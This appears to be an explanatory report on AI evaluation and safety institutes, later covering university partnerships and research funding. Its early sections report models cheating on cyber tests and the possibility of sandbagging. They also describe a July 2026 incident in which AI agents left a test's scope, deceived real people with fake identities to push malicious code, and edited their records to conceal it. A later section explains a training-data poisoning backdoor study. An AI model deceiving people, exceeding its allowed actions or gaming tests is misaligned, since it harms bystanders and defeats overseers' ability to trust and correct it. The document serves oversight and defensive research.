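More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training methods matter more than ability. At least one non-American model, GLM-5.3, also cheated to get some correct answers in Irregular's tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Asking a model whether it cheated on a test is unreliable. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI instead has a second language model read the full record of each run and flag suspicious actions. To estimate how many cases this monitor misses, AISI tested it on examples that people had already found. Staff also review the records by hand before AISI publishes a capability result. As far as AISI knows,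 no successful cheating has inflated its published scores, but it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. The simplest check is to plot the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising when the test stops, testers should report it as a minimum. They can also try to reproduce the developer's published results. The US centre did this for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks, which helped to rule out a faulty set-up. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By the end of 2025, AISI had found that some models could do this when told to, but had no evidence of a model doing it unprompted.

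Tests also become less useful as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest cyber tasks every time, even with the low token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap. When a model solves every task, nobody can tell whether its true horizon is 12 hours, the length of the longest task, or 12 days. The warning signs are scores near 100 per cent and a margin of error with no sensible upper limit. In the US centre's GLM-5.2 report, five leading models all scored between 95 and 100 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks barely distinguished them. AISI is keeping the low cap while it builds harder tests, which keeps horizons measurable but understates what the models can do. Harder tests may not be enough for long, as METR (2026) points out that many benchmarks based on human performance stop being useful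 once models become very good.

Finally, a test may differ from the real world in ways that limit what its results show. The Last Ones has no defenders, does not penalise an agent for setting off alarms, and contains an attack route that its designers built in. The agent also starts inside the network. Success therefore shows that a model could attack a small, poorly protected company once it had access to the network, but gives little evidence that it could attack a well-defended organisation such as a bank. Testers can identify such differences by comparing the simulation with real networks, then change one feature at a time to measure its effect on the score. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges for this reason.

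A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff. Reviewers can search the records for remarks suggesting that a model suspects a test, but a model may not write its suspicion down. More realistic tests should reduce the problem, but they are riskier. AISI gives some agents open internet access because a real attacker would have it, and AISI names that access as one of two conditions central to its July 2026 incident.

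## When a test itself reveals a new danger

In July 2026, UK AISI set out to measure how well AI agents could attack a simulated network. Some of the agents also targeted real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute had not planned for a model that would deceive strangers to finish a task.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

The test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents tried tasks such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on so agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour in public versions of the models. Both choices were normal in its cyber tests.

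Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of runs in which its own model, Mythos 5, did so, which makes it possible to complete the count:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
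| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Agents also tried to get real people and other AI systems to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

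The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of their sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems.

AISI gives several causes for the agents' misbehavior. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because models with alignment training had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models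 improved.

### From the alert to the restart

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, isolated the machines and cut off internal access to its most capable models. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier.

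Staff then went through all 122 runs. AISI also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It informed GitHub, where the agent had submitted its malicious code, and they worked together to remove what the agents had left and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert.

It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the institute had by then made the three changes it promised in August:

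- Tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify instead of granting by default.
- Monitoring that follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block an action.
- A reassessment of how it designs evaluations and the environments they run in.

AISI calls this the first phase, so some of the work remains.

The outside review is taking longer. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR do it. In late October it was still giving METR transcripts and access, and by mid-November its blog listed no finished review. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate four incidents in the company's own tests, but a report on those would not cover what happened at AISI. Until the AISI review appears, the detailed public accounts come from the organisation that ran the test and the company that made the model.

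### Why Mythos 5 went ahead

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to treat them that way, the confusing test would be mostly to blame.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

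After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked anyway in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question's wording, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyse, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

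The researchers also looked at how the models argued. Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant and often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found pointed towards a simulated maintainer. If the models were merely confused, they should also have made some mistakes in the other direction, so this supports the researchers' suggestion of "motivated reasoning", in which a model argues towards the conclusion that it may continue.

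Anthropic found much the same in four incidents of its own, in which a misconfigured test gave its models internet access after they had been told they had none. One of the four also involved Mythos 5. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed that case, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. AISI's alert came from network traffic, which does not depend on how the model describes its actions.

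### Steps for other testers

AISI's response suggests a procedure that other institutes could follow, although some of the steps pull against each other.

1. **Stop every run that shares the set-up.** Stopping only the agent that set off the alert is not enough, since others may be doing the same thing or using what it left behind.
2. **Preserve the records.** Staff should isolate machines before they clean them, and keep full transcripts. The October study depended on this, because the researchers restarted the model from a point in the original run. AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation see unredacted transcripts, and gave a larger group redacted ones.
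3. **Inform those affected.** They may need to remove code or close an account, and should be able to do so before a public report draws attention to them.
4. **Publish what happened, and be slower to explain why.** Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents quickly and stated that its models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. It later found a fourth incident and concluded that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements. AISI's first report left the question open.
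5. **Repair the test environment, whatever is wrong with the model.** AISI (2026) argues that an environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Better training may take months, but an institute can restrict internet access itself.
6. **Set conditions for resuming.** AISI named its three changes in August and reported on them in October, so outsiders had something to compare. An independent check before the restart would have been more convincing. Waiting has a cost too, because developers go on releasing models while the tests are paused.

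### The American key practices

In October 2026, the US centre, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). It lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, sorted into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

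The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. It counts even if it affects nobody outside. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Neither term requires actual harm, so both cover the early signs that institutes look for in incident reports. A definition that covered only explicit limits might have missed AISI's incident, because AISI had never told its agents not to deceive strangers.

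The agencies do not treat an agent's actions as uninstructed if it was following an attacker's instructions. A case from July is harder to classify, because the agents used instructions that another agent had left for them.

Several of the practices address weaknesses that AISI found in its own set-up:

| Weakness in July | American practice |
|---|---|
| Agents could reach the open internet | Allow only listed destinations where possible, through a monitored gateway |
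| The instructions did not rule out approaching outsiders | State the scope of the task and any limits on it |
| Agents shared accounts and messages | Limit communication between agents to intended channels |
| Monitoring noticed the activity after three days | Watch for unexpected activity, and build ways to block or end it rapidly |

The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. They would use AI systems only where a stray action could not harm critical systems, which is sensible given how the July test went.

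The three practices in the reporting stage are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. All are voluntary, so a company can adopt the technical controls and keep its incidents to itself. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Without a common scale, different developers may rate similar incidents as serious or minor. AISI also published its own view of best practice for developers the same month, and the Australian government's cyber security site has guidance on *Securing AI testing environments*.

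### Careless testing or good science?

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, takes the harsher view of AISI. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had some warning that models might disregard a test's limits, although their deception of real people was new. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had published its finding that models cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations.

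Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, calls the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Anthropic's experience also supports this view. The company admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found in its own incidents. It had never tried a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An evaluator that runs only unambiguous, solvable tests would probably have missed the behaviour too.

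Hobbhahn agrees with Martin, though, that monitoring built for the test should have been running from the start, so they disagree less than it first seems. AISI needed a difficult and realistic test, but it did not need to expose strangers to it, since the October study produced the same attacks without an internet connection. A filter on outgoing traffic would have lost some information, because an agent blocked at the first step never shows what it would do when a maintainer objects. That is a reasonable tradeoff, and a simulated maintainer can supply much of the missing information.

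Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the phrase "going rogue" for AI because it hides the human decisions: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." This describes the original test well, since AISI had asked for hacking and set few limits. It fits the later experiment less well, because Mythos 5 sometimes attacked after its own summary included an instruction not to.

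The incident may also affect testers' access to models. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements are fair after a summer of escaped tests, but they also give a developer another reason to turn a tester away.

### What July says about ordinary use

A model that completes a task in a test can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound, and warns that it is unclear how far an ability carries over to other settings. The same caution applies to tendencies. The July runs prove that Mythos 5 could sustain a deception nobody had asked for, but they don't show how often it would do so in ordinary use.

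The results do not give a firm rate even for this test. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 to 35 per cent by the usual formula. But that formula assumes that the runs were independent, and some agents were using what others had left behind. The five other models did not misbehave, but this is weak evidence that they would not, because each had only about nine runs. A model with nine clean runs could still misbehave up to 28 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent confidence.

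The public does not get these models with the filters off. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But some people, including developers' own researchers, work under conditions closer to the test, so AISI warns about capable agents in internal research and other settings with privileged access.

Simulated tests do not endanger outsiders, but their results are harder to interpret. In one of Anthropic's reconstructions, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Across Anthropic's simulated replications, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these tests cannot show how the models would treat a real target.

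Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this in July when the people involved were real, so the claim is a poor excuse. Good behaviour needs similar care, because a model may avoid bad behaviour only when it suspects a test.

AISI has since built 100 simulated scenarios to measure this unexpected behaviour. In each, a model works on a cyber challenge and might attack somebody unrelated to the challenge. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, but left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

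## Choosing how to work with universities

Institutes turn to university researchers when a question needs skills, people or time their own staff lack. For example, studying how chatbots change political opinions requires psychologists and tens of thousands of participants as well as AI specialists.

### What universities add

UK AISI ran that study with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with a model that tried to change their mind, while a control group did not. Everyone then rated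 the statement again. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made.

Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its prompt did so by up to 27 per cent. These are relative gains, so a 51 per cent increase would raise a 6-point effect to about 9 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point on average, so a law against using personal data to target voters would not prevent most of the effect. The methods that worked best made models put more information into the conversation, but also made them less accurate. The participants were paid, and voters who can close the window at any time are probably harder to persuade.

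The study had to be large because some of the effects were small. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They need roughly this many people in each group:

**n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If σ is 20 points (an invented figure), detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 250 people per group, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 6,300. University psychologists run experiments like this routinely and already have ethics boards to approve them.

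Outside researchers also bring technical knowledge. In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. In data poisoning, an attacker hides malicious documents in a model's training data to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model reads a chosen phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues used a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish.

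The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They trained each combination three times to see how much the result depended on chance. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

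The attack needed only 250 documents on the largest model, the same number as on the smallest. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would have meant more than 5,000 documents for the largest model. Almost anyone can put 250 pages on the internet, so the attack is much more practical than it seemed. The study leaves open whether the same number would work on much larger models, or for a more harmful behaviour such as writing insecure code. Few university groups could afford to train 72 models, so a study like this usually needs a partner with a lot of computing power.

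Academics can also criticise a government programme in public, which its own staff rarely do. At a New Delhi conference in October 2026, a senior official described India's work on AI safety. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026).

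Finally, universities train the people institutes later want to hire. Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that Canada's first ten safety grants each paid for up to two postdoctoral researchers. Together, the grants could pay for up to 20 people, a substantial number in a small field.

### What universities lack

University researchers rarely have security clearance, and they usually get a model when the public does. The US centre can get much greater access through its partnerships. According to slides from NIST (2026), it had memoranda of understanding with three frontier developers, UK AISI and another federal agency in March 2026. This type of agreement gives testers early access to models and waives the terms of service, so they can attack a model's safeguards without breaking their contract.

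Carnegie Mellon and the University of Illinois have a different type of agreement, under which partners share private benchmarks and data with the centre. This helps the centre test models but does not give the universities early access to them. A professor who wants to attack a commercial model's safeguards may have to ask the developer for permission that the centre already has.

Universities are also slow. An institute may have a few weeks with a model before release, while academic grants take months to award and journals take months to review results. The persuasion study appeared in *Science* in December 2025, but the newest models it tested dated from early that year. This delay matters less for a finding about how persuasion works than for a decision to release a particular model.

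### Putting the institute inside an existing body

Singapore chose Nanyang Technological University to host its AI safety institute. The institute is part of the university's Digital Trust Centre, which also researches other technologies for making digital systems trustworthy. The centre says that the government's digital agency, IMDA, and the National Research Foundation have funded it with a $50 million grant since October 2022. The institute dates from 2024, so it could start inside a working research centre. It concentrates on testing, safe design, content assurance (such as identifying AI-generated material) and governance.

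A university host can recruit academics and supervise students without setting up anything new. But it competes with other universities for grants and staff, and those universities may not want to share their best ideas with a rival. The Digital Trust Centre intends the institute to bring together researchers from across Singapore. That is easier in a city-state with a handful of universities than in India or the United States.

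Korea and Japan chose technical bodies as hosts instead. Korea's host, ETRI, is a large state-funded electronics laboratory. When the Korean institute opened in November 2024, it formed a consortium with 24 companies, universities and research organisations. Japan's host, the IPA, is a government agency that also works on cybersecurity and runs national IT examinations. Hosts like these already have engineers, secure computers and a legal department. University researchers contribute from outside, so they have less say over what the institute studies.

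France set up INESIA to coordinate four existing organisations rather than creating a new one: the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. This is cheap, and nobody has to change employer. But each body keeps its own budget and managers, so the coordinators may find it hard to get people released from other work in an emergency.

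### Spreading the work across universities

India planned a hub that would divide the work among many partners. Under the design published by IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, each partner sets up a "cell" that acts as part of the institute. Universities, companies, start-ups and other research bodies could all apply. Partners can propose areas of work, but the hub assigns the tasks and can change them as needs change. This design lets a large country use specialists wherever they live, and the hub can prevent two cells from doing the same work.

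The hub has been slow to appear. The government announced it in January 2025, in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), and invited partners that May. In July 2026 a minister told parliament that the institute "is being established", according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI. That October, Business Standard reported that 13 safety projects were in place and that officials planned more once the institute was formally set up. The projects could begin without the institute, but nobody can judge how well the hub works until it exists.

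In one round in India, a committee chose five projects from more than 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The projects include work on bias audits and on testing how well systems withstand stress. Given how few proposals were chosen, India seems to have more willing researchers than money or staff to manage them.

Canada delegated its academic programme to CIFAR, a research organisation that already managed much of the country's AI strategy. CIFAR works with three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. The federal government funds the programme, while CIFAR sets the theme of each call and selects from the projects researchers propose. Government-directed projects go through a separate stream at the National Research Council.

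The programme has $27 million, in Canadian dollars, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Its awards up to March 2026 were:

| Awards | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First one-year projects | 10 | $100,000 each |
| Networks on dialect bias in AI and on fake evidence in courts | 2 | $700,000 each |
| Alignment projects, as part of a UK-led coalition | 4 | $165,000 each |
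| Projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars | 8 | More than $1 million in all |

Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* gives the figures for the networks, CIFAR (2026) gives those for the alignment projects, and Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, gives those for the last group. The awards total a little over $4 million, about 15 per cent of the programme's budget. Small grants are a sensible way to start a field, because CIFAR can renew the successful ones. But a one-year grant is too short for most doctoral students, and researchers may spend much of the year looking for the next grant.

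### Shared laboratories and centres of excellence

A shared laboratory lets government specialists and academics work on the same problems. The UK set up the Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with about £8 million of public money and invited companies to add more. Its founding partners included the intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The security agencies can suggest problems that academics would not otherwise hear about. Academics can publish the unclassified work, while classified results stay with people who have clearance.

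A centre of excellence is a university group or research body with a lasting public role and funding in one field. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST announced $20 million for an institute on trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland, with George Washington and Morgan State universities among its partners. In 2024 NIST put $6 million into a centre on AI measurement at Carnegie Mellon. Funding on this scale can support a research group for several years, long enough to build a test, find its faults and improve it. A centre's researchers normally choose their own methods and publish under their own names, within a programme agreed with the funder.

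An AI centre of excellence does not necessarily work on safety. India has approved 58 such centres, but they are separate from its safety institute, and it is setting them up with state governments and industry.

### The NIST consortium

NIST's consortium is the largest of these partnerships. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought together more than 280 organisations, including universities, companies and non-profits. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American AI technology. FedScoop described the change as part of a wider shift under President Trump.

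NIST set up six task groups. They work on:

- draft standards for testing AI
- ways to label risks in AI systems
- gaps in evaluation methods
- flaws in language models that matter for intelligence analysis
- templates for documenting data and models
- chemical and biological security.

The last of these is a group from the old consortium that NIST is restarting. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026. New members join on a first-come, first-served basis if they pass NIST's checks. Foreign organisations can apply, but individuals cannot.

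Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Under a CRADA, US law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff, equipment and services to its partners, but not money. A university therefore has to pay for its researchers' time, which favours large companies and rich universities. In return, members help shape NIST's methods before NIST publishes them. A consortium is good for finding out whether hundreds of organisations can use the same test, but much less suited to one difficult experiment.

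The table compares the forms. None of them gives university researchers an unreleased model by right, since that depends on agreements with developers.

| Form | Who sets the questions | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| University host (Singapore) | The institute, with the government's digital agency | Government | The institute and its researchers |
| Hub with academic cells (India, planned) | The hub, after proposals from partners | Government | Depends on the grant terms |
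| National programme (Canada) | CIFAR sets themes and researchers propose projects | Federal government | The researchers |
| Federation (France) | Government coordinators and the member bodies | Members' existing state funding | Each body, except for secret work |
| Technical host (Korea, Japan) | The institute and its ministries | Government | The institute |
| Shared laboratory (UK) | Security agencies and research partners | Government, with some industry money | Researchers, except for classified work |
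| University centre (US) | The researchers, within an agreed programme | NIST or the NSF | The researchers |
| Consortium (US) | NIST, through its task groups | Members cover their own costs | NIST; members have limits on what they may say |

### Who may publish

Consortium members have unusually little freedom to speak about their work with NIST. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe the consortium publicly only by using a fixed three-sentence text. They may share NIST's own announcements on social media, but must send NIST any "external piece", such as an op-ed, for review and clearance.

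NIST reasonably does not want a company to advertise its membership as a government endorsement, and the fixed text prevents that. But the restriction goes further than necessary. A professor who thinks a task group has chosen a poor test would have to ask the agency's press office before writing a newspaper article about it. The rules seem aimed at publicity rather than scientific papers, though a cautious university lawyer might not rely on that. A narrower rule against implying endorsement would protect NIST just as well and leave members free to criticise.

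Secrecy is sometimes justified, for instance when a study shows how AI helps people make weapons. Publishing the data-poisoning study is easier to justify, because developers need to know about the weakness to defend against it, and the published backdoor only produces gibberish. A good agreement distinguishes these cases in advance. For example, it might give the institute 30 days to remove specific dangerous details, provided it explains why, but no power to stop a paper because its conclusion is inconvenient. An expert from outside both organisations could settle disputes.

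Freedom to publish also matters less if researchers cannot choose what to study. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) describes the Canadian programme as both independent and a core part of the government's institute. Both can be true, because CIFAR chooses the projects and the government decides whether to fund the programme. The programme still limits which subjects it supports. Lowey reported at its start that it would focus on current and emerging risks rather than the longer-term possibility that AI could threaten human survival, and that it would not fund work on environmental effects.

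### Company money in the same laboratories

In July 2026 Anthropic committed $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research, including credits for using its Claude models at leading universities and AI institutes (Nichols, 2026, *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*). The money is not only for safety, but it is a large sum compared with a $27 million public AI safety programme. A laboratory could easily have both public money to study AI risks and free credits from a company whose models it studies.

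Credits help universities run millions of model queries, which their budgets rarely cover. They also influence research, even when nobody gives an order. Researchers tend to study the model they can use for free, so a rival's model gets less attention. They may also hesitate to publish a harsh result if their credits are due for renewal. The poisoning study shows that a company can take part in useful work on a weakness that affects its own products. Studies that nobody proposed because they might offend a sponsor are harder to identify.

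Disclosing funding helps, but readers still cannot tell whether the money affected the research. An institute can do more by paying for the computing when a study compares companies, and by asking a group with different funding to repeat an important result.

### When the government changes its mind

University work can take longer than a minister's term in office. For example, the American consortium's original members joined a safety body and had to sign an amendment to stay in one that also promotes American technology. The consortium changed less than its new name suggests. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its main risk framework, but the consortium's intelligence analysis group still covers the subject. The chemical and biological group also remains.

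Individual grants are more exposed to changes in government priorities. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would no longer support research intended to combat misinformation, and it cancelled grants that did not match its new priorities. A student halfway through a doctorate cannot easily change subject when an agency's priorities change.

UK AISI's change of name also meant that it no longer focused on disinformation spread with AI, according to Fortune (2025). The persuasion study, which measured how often models used false claims to persuade people, still appeared ten months later with several AISI staff among its authors. The Alan Turing Institute came under more direct pressure in July 2025, when the technology secretary told it to concentrate on defence and national security and linked its long-term funding to the change.

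New priorities can also bring money. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026 included more than $200 million in commitments to Mila, Amii, Vector and the Canadian safety institute. In September the government also put Mila in charge of its work on open-source AI. The minister said the backing was "in the tens of millions", though Mila and the government were still negotiating, according to *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (Nichols, 2026). The extra money may help Mila's safety researchers, or they may find that its managers now have another priority.

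A federation such as INESIA is probably the hardest to redirect quickly, because each member has its own duties and budget. A programme run by an outside organisation, like Canada's, has some protection against sudden redirection, while a consortium that an agency can rename by publishing a notice has very little.

### How to choose

It makes sense to start with what the study needs. If it needs state secrets, the options are the institute's own staff or a shared laboratory with cleared researchers. If it needs an unreleased model, the institute can hire academics part-time or on loan, so that they work under its agreement with the developer. This arrangement is workable, since some researchers on the persuasion study had posts at both UK AISI and Oxford.

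Most other studies need neither, and a university can lead them. A one-year grant is enough to find out whether an idea is promising. Studying how AI companions affect teenagers over several years, for example, requires a centre with stable funding, because the centre has to keep the same staff and stay in touch with the same families. A consortium is better when the difficulty is getting many organisations to measure something the same way.

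A government that has no institute yet must also decide where to put one. A small country with one or two strong universities can reasonably copy Singapore. A country whose expertise is spread across state laboratories can use the French model and avoid the cost of a new body. A large country may eventually want India's design, but it would be better to appoint the hub's staff before recruiting dozens of partners.

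One country can use several forms at once, as the United States does. The terms often matter more than the form. Before work begins, the institute and the university should agree in writing on who can delay a paper and for how long, what company funding the laboratory receives, and what happens to students and data if a new minister ends the programme. The last point is easy to forget. A promise to fund existing doctoral students until they finish would cost little compared with the rest of the programme and would make the next group easier to recruit.

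## Funding outside research and getting usable results

An institute that funds outside researchers has to tell them what it wants to know, choose whom to pay and find someone who will use the results. The last task is the easiest to neglect, because a programme can spend its whole budget and produce dozens of papers without changing any test or rule.

### Publishing the problems

UK AISI begins by publishing the problems it wants solved. *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, from March 2025, covers control, alignment and safeguards against misuse. Some of its problems are narrow enough to build a study around, such as how accurately a person can check an agent's work in a limited time after an AI monitor flags it as suspicious. Others are closer to whole research fields, such as how to reward an AI system correctly for work that people cannot judge efficiently.

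A list like this mostly helps people who already know the field. AISI also wanted mathematicians, economists and psychologists for its Alignment Project, so it sorted the problems by academic discipline. AISI's *Our priority research areas* starts from two challenges: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. It then turns these into questions for each discipline, so economists can go directly to the ones in their field. AISI warns that some subjects have longer entries only because its staff and collaborators have worked on them more, but applicants may still take length as a sign of importance.

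### The Singapore Consensus of 2026

One institute's list of research priorities reflects what its own staff know, but Singapore has twice brought scientists together to agree on a wider list, in April 2025 and on 18–19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result of the second meeting and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 14-member steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed, as did people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes and the EU AI Office. None of the listed contributors came from the US centre. All of them took part as individuals, so their employers have not agreed to the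 priorities.

The writers based their draft on the *International AI Safety Report* and other lists of research priorities. They sent it to the steering committee and everyone at the meeting, then revised it through several rounds of written and in-person comments. This process works well for removing disputed claims, but it gives people little reason to remove a topic. The final version covers seven policy areas, from cyberattacks to mental health, with several priorities in each.

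Casper and Mindermann do single out three groups of priorities as critical after the past year's developments:

- **Misuse:** preventing and withstanding AI-assisted cyberattacks, sexual abuse material and biological or chemical attacks.
- **Open-weight models:** finding safeguards that survive when users retrain a model, and preparing society for cases where they fail.
- **AI that resists oversight:** building evaluations and controls that work on models that recognise a test, and checking the AI systems that developers now use to supervise other AI.

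The 2025 edition had three parts: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth, societal resilience, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. Its companion report lists ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs.

The most useful passages for research funders are about problems that more research will not solve. Casper and Mindermann consider the science on AI-generated child sexual abuse material comparatively mature. Limited standardisation and adoption, and the ease with which people remove safeguards, hold back progress. Funding another detection tool would probably achieve less than persuading companies to use the existing ones.

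### From the call to the final report

The rules for the Alignment Project, in AISI's *How to apply*, show how a grant programme works in practice:

1. **Write the call.** AISI published five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply.
2. **Screen short proposals.** Teams first sent only an outline. AISI planned to choose its shortlist within a week of the September 2025 deadline.
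3. **Improve the best ones.** Each shortlisted team had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor".
4. **Decide.** A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals. Otherwise, sponsors would have judged work they had helped to write.
5. **Provide resources.** A package could include money, computing credits and advice from specialists, for a project of 6 to 24 months.
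6. **Review progress.** AISI pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones.
7. **Collect the results.** Each team submits a final report, and AISI checks whether it has met the agreed outcomes.

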